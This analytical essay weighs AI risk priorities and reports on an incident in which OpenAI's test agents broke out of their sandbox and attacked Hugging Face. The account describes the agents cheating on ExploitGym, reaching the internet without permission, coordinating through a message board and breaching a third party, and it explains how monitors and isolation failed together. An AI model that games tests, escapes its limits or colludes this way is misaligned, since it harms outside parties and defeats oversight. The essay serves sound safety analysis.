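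On this view, researchers should first work on the question of who may give orders to an obedient AI workforce, because the answer will be hard to change once the orders are effective.

The survey's 18% figure is weaker support for this view than it appears, because the panel's definition of power centralisation combined the concentration of power and resources with an unfair distribution of benefits. One expert may have imagined a dictatorship and another a few extremely rich companies. Those outcomes need different remedies, and only the first resembles the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

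The main objection to the power-first order is that dividing power fairly does not make the technology safe. Ten equally powerful developers could each build a misaligned system, and competition between them might make this more likely. Spreading powerful models widely would also give more criminals access to them. A defender can answer that several parties could share power without copying the weights, by jointly controlling one model under rules about what any of them may order it to do. This arrangement still depends on alignment, because the rules are useless if the model does not follow them.

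### Spreading the effort

One argument for a balanced portfolio is that nobody knows precisely how much extra work on each problem would help. If the effect could be ten times larger or smaller than the estimate, as in the invented example, the estimate is too uncertain to justify putting every researcher on one problem. The first people to work on a problem may also find the easiest improvements, leaving less for later researchers to achieve. And some expertise takes years to build, so a field that abandoned a problem could not quickly return to it if new evidence showed it to be more serious.

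Because the problems are connected, some work might reduce several risks at once, and someone choosing that work does not need to settle which risk is largest. Preventing a race might have this effect, as in the earlier calculation with correlated risks. An independent audit might too, if it covers a model's behaviour, the security of its weights and the people who control it.

But a balanced portfolio need not be split equally. In the invented example, the best split was five to one, and finding it required estimates of the size of each risk and the effect of extra work. Funders can also use balance as an excuse to leave existing budgets alone, since every team can say that its share contributes to the balance. To avoid this, a funder could ask what each team would do with 10% more money and what it would drop with 10% less. The answers would give a rough idea of where extra money would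 do the most good, even without a probability for each catastrophe.

A single person usually cannot spread their effort across several problems as a field can. A cryptographer who would be excellent at protecting model weights and mediocre at drafting treaties should probably work on security, even if more people are needed for treaty work. The field's overall effort can still be balanced when most of its members specialise.

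### How OpenAI chooses what to track

Companies also have to decide which dangers to test for, and OpenAI has published its criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI gives the closest attention to "tracked categories" of ability, which create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

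- Plausible: people can identify a way in which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the abilities that the harm depends on.
- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold above.
- Net new: people could not have done the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

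Three categories qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research). A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing development: early evidence that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and the Hugging Face attack.

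These criteria differ from the four criteria for choosing the next researcher. They cover severity, but not how much work others are already doing or how much extra work would help. Leaving these out is reasonable for a company deciding what to test in its own models, since it is responsible for those models no matter who else is working on the problem.

Using measurability as a criterion, however, favours dangers for which good tests already exist. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier of "research categories" even though they were as destructive as before, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. The lower tier also includes several abilities that would make a misaligned model more dangerous, such as deliberately performing badly in tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and copying itself without permission.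 OpenAI treats misalignment mainly as one of two ways a tracked ability could cause harm, along with malicious users.

The last criterion makes gradual harms less likely to qualify. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not be instantaneous, and people could argue for decades about whether it was still reversible. The resulting list is close to the misuse-first order, with self-improvement as the main exception. Competition is also missing from the list, although it could affect the safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

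OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a category in the first version of its framework. It argued that many of the challenges need solutions from society as a whole and that the risks did not meet its criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves these risks to other policies, including limits on political campaigning with OpenAI's products and investigations of influence operations.

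*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. But it argues that no society could cope with persuasion at the level the framework's first version called Critical, and that such a framework is meant to measure a danger long before it becomes a problem. This is a strong objection to dropping the measurements. If OpenAI needs society's help with persuasion, that is a reason to do more than test its models, but it does not explain why the company should stop tracking their ability to persuade.

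OpenAI later covered persuasion again, as harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet specific regulatory obligations. The framework also covers loss of control, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. The EU's code of practice names the same four risks. Regulation can therefore make a company assess a danger that its own criteria left out.

OpenAI's priorities have also moved towards alignment. In August 2026 it said it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework and promised to revise the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes stricter requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI had apparently not published a third version of the framework by then. The Hugging Face attack seems to have raised the priority of misalignment faster than any formal review of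 the criteria did.

### A list that rivals could sign

An international group faces a different difficulty because its members may disagree about the largest danger and also compete with one another. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) combines proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen earlier documents, and was revised in response to the participants' comments.

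"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" groups topics by the stage at which a safeguard works. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers how to specify, build and verify a trustworthy system. Control covers monitoring and intervention after the system is developed, including research on making society more resilient. This plan can include both a filter against weapons requests and a test for hidden goals without anyone having to decide whether misuse or misalignment matters more.

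Song and colleagues state that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. Their document leaves out policy research, so a government that treated it as a complete list of priorities would miss much of the work Christiano recommends and nearly all of the work on distribution.

Song and colleagues offer a way to choose among technical projects when rivals cannot agree on an order. They look for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing results, just as Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information. Their examples include verification methods, risk management standards, and tests for dangerous abilities. A better test for whether a model can help with a cyber attack gives its inventor little commercial advantage, and every government and company that fears such an attack has a reason to want it.

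## How do the parts work together in practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. All five problems played a part in the attack or its aftermath. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside study of the agents' messages and written reasoning, conducted on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

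### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. To pass, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without access to the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

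The first signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that cannot find a file leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff link it to ExploitGym but decide that the test need not stop |
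| 4–7 July | The service breaks down; OpenAI discovers that agents had taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it informs Hugging Face and then the public |

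About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them took part.

The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the secret string. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to fake success, and within hours they could work out the strings without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated scorer to check the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was running no such check, so the strings alone would have earned a perfect score.

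Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for the solutions themselves. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test.

The outside investigation had limits. The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and a range of dates, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. None of the questions covered how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

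### What each problem contributed

The clearest failure was in alignment. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and before joining the attack, many agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They were misaligned by Christiano's definition, because they were not trying to do what their operator wanted. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. OpenAI traced the behaviour to training, which had rewarded cheating that the graders missed. In one of the research model's training runs, attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common over time.

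Security failed at both companies. The agents escaped from OpenAI's systems and got into Hugging Face's. Some Hugging Face users had also left their login details exposed on the internet, where the agents found them.

The attack was not misuse, because nobody asked for it, but safeguards against misuse might have stopped it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure everything the models could do. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during this test. That result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. If it is right, ordinary customers faced much less danger from these models than Hugging Face did.

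The attack also distributed risk unfairly. OpenAI ran the test to learn about its own models, and it reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face had no part in the test, yet the agents ran commands on its live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

Governance was weak inside OpenAI. Staff saw warnings, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the message board meant. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. This does not settle who should pay for the damage.

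### Misalignment or bad engineering?

METR calls the attack a "misalignment incident". Others blame poor programming and weak security. An article in Breakthrough Journal discusses both views and comes closer to the second. Its two writers have mostly worked on environmental debates and claim no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They point out that training had rewarded cheating, and that OpenAI set the agents impossible tasks with almost unlimited computing budgets and ran them in a poorly secured environment with standard safeguards turned off.

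The article also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an order not to cheat. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but Christiano's definition covers only the disobedient model, and the Hugging Face agents meet that definition. The article's explanation is also compatible with METR's, because training that rewards cheating is one way a developer can produce a misaligned model, whether or not the model has anything like a will of its own.

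The article's stronger point is that every prominent incident has involved models in training or under test, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. OpenAI's comparison with its own products supports this. But Hugging Face suffered a real attack from a model that was never meant for sale. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of similar improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so one company's careless programming is less likely to have been the whole cause.

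The diagnosis matters because it determines what a developer would repair.

| Diagnosis | What to fix | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating | Catch and penalise cheating; train models to respect the limits of a task | The model learns to cheat in ways the graders miss |
| The test was badly designed | Remove impossible tasks; limit how long agents can work | A customer sets an impossible task without realising it |
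| Isolation was weak | Separate agents from each other and from the internet | A model finds a new gap |
| The response was too slow | Give staff a duty to stop a suspicious test | The monitors do not notice anything suspicious |

There is good evidence that the test design mattered. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in the test, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others. Leaving them out would probably have removed most of the pressure to cheat in this test, but it would not help a hospital that asks an agent to fix a flaw that can't be fixed.

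Better isolation was also necessary, but OpenAI's experience since July suggests that it is not enough. On 20 September, after two months of work on tighter security, a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitor that catches a past attack is easier to design than one that catches the next attack, so the monitoring needs testing on new cases.

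A developer can make all four repairs, and OpenAI's plan includes versions of each. The disagreement still affects how much a repair should reassure people. If weak isolation was the main cause, OpenAI could safely resume its work after rebuilding the test environment. If training was the main cause, the same tendencies could reappear wherever a model has valuable access and a task it cannot complete. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause.

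### Why safeguards fail together

Several imperfect safeguards can give strong protection if they fail independently. Suppose a company relies on alignment training, a monitor that watches what an AI agent does, and a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

If a shared cause defeats all three at once one time in 100, and they otherwise fail independently as before, the chance of complete failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the 0.1% chance without a shared cause, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

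| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three, with the shared cause | 1.10% |
| A fourth added, which the shared cause also defeats | 1.01% |
| Three, with the shared cause half as common | 0.60% |
| A fourth added, which the shared cause does not affect | 0.11% |

Adding another safeguard of the same kind therefore achieves very little. One that would still work when the others fail is much more useful.

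The failures in the July attack had shared causes. OpenAI treated the test as internal research and turned the filters off for that reason. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on employees' coding work, so both safeguards were weak during the test. The shared service gave agents both a way to escape and a way to cooperate. One agent's discovery could quickly reach hundreds of others, so their escape attempts were no longer independent.

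One safeguard can weaken another. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of misbehaviour. But Großmann cites research in which training a model against such a monitor encouraged it to hide its misbehaviour. To avoid this, OpenAI's training guidelines from September 2026 recommend hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders, according to The Indian Express. The guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that an agent that escapes its sandbox cannot also mislead investigators.

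### From training to release

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a strategy based on three safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security limits what a model can reach.

The strategy also changed how staff handle alerts that may or may not be serious. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff who investigated the 27 June alert would have had to stop the test, because they had found that the activity was real.

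In November, OpenAI explained that it relies on different safeguards at different stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | A sandbox with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | More of the internet, staff chat, code and internal systems | Alignment, live monitoring and controls on the wider system |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and controls on the wider system, such as filters and a second model that checks risky actions |

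Early in training, a developer has little evidence about how a model will behave, so it is safest to assume that the model might misbehave and to restrict its access. But a model that isolated can't do useful work. An employee who wants it to repair a program has to give it the program, and a customer may want it to read email or make payments. Each new permission reduces the isolation, so other safeguards have to make up for the loss.

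As a result, the company depends more on alignment as the possible damage grows, although alignment is the hardest of these safeguards to verify. Much of the evidence about alignment comes from the sandbox, where a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. These attempts test the isolation well, but they provide less evidence about what a model would do with an employee's passwords if nobody had asked it to attack anything.

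Monitoring remains important at every stage, but how well it works also depends on the model, because an agent that writes down its plan to cheat is much easier to catch than one that doesn't. In July, the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. Future models may not, so during training and before release, OpenAI measures how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour.

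IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would help in a fast-moving attack, but it would not have helped in June, because the staff had seen the alert and chose to let the test continue.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, instead of waiting for someone else to show that it is dangerous.

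If a model has already broken into another company's systems, its developer can't argue that the model is incapable of severe harm, so the safety case has to rely on safeguards.

Suppose the fictional company wants to run its security agent on a hospital's network. It might argue that the agent rarely tries to leave the billing system, that network controls would stop it if it did, and that a monitor would alert staff in time if the controls failed. Each claim needs evidence, such as repeated tests with tasks the agent can't complete. The company also has to show that no single fault, such as one stolen administrator's password, would disable both the controls and the monitor.

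A good safety case also lists its assumptions and sets out what the company will do if one turns out to be false. A case for the ExploitGym tests would probably have listed the assumptions that the agents could not contact each other or reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw both happen around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. If the company had committed in advance to stop testing when an assumption failed, it would have had to stop then.

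OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability adds complexity. The example above uses invented figures (one failure in ten and one shared cause in 100), and developers have few reliable estimates to replace them. A safety case can expose a missing safeguard or a doubtful assumption even if nobody can calculate the total risk.

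The developer also has an interest in the conclusion. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group and a committee of the nonprofit's board may review decisions to move a model to the next stage. Christiano joined that committee after the attack. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Christiano said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. He added that joining was not an endorsement and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

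### Slowing down

A pause stops people from running a system they have reason to distrust and gives them time to repair the safeguards or collect more evidence, but it does not make the model safer by itself. A pause also complements a safety case, because a company that cannot argue convincingly for moving to the next stage has to wait until it can.

OpenAI has paused work on some of its models several times since July. It stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, while it gathered evidence about safety from smaller runs. After the escape in September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

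In November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company wanted stronger alignment and security before it began. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and had repaired over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

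OpenAI and Anthropic both combine alignment, monitoring and security, but OpenAI's pauses in the summer and September mostly followed evidence that something had gone wrong, while Anthropic's delay came before training began. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic's Claude models have also escaped from testing and broken into three companies.

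*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. It calls for Congress to require outside audits, as well as risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use. Independent experts would also work inside each company with the same access as employees. Such an expert could have questioned the decision to continue testing in June, whereas the METR and Redwood investigators arrived only after the damage had occurred.

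The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy relies on "operational excellence", the belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. In thezvi's view, Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. The objection is strongest if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, because a company could then repair every known flaw in six weeks and still not be ready to build one. But those six weeks could be very useful if today's main dangers come from careless training and weak isolation.

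On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit. OpenAI's leaders argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They suggested that the first limit focus on whether people could still monitor the model.

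OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Shared limits would address that disadvantage, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. The scores also do not capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.
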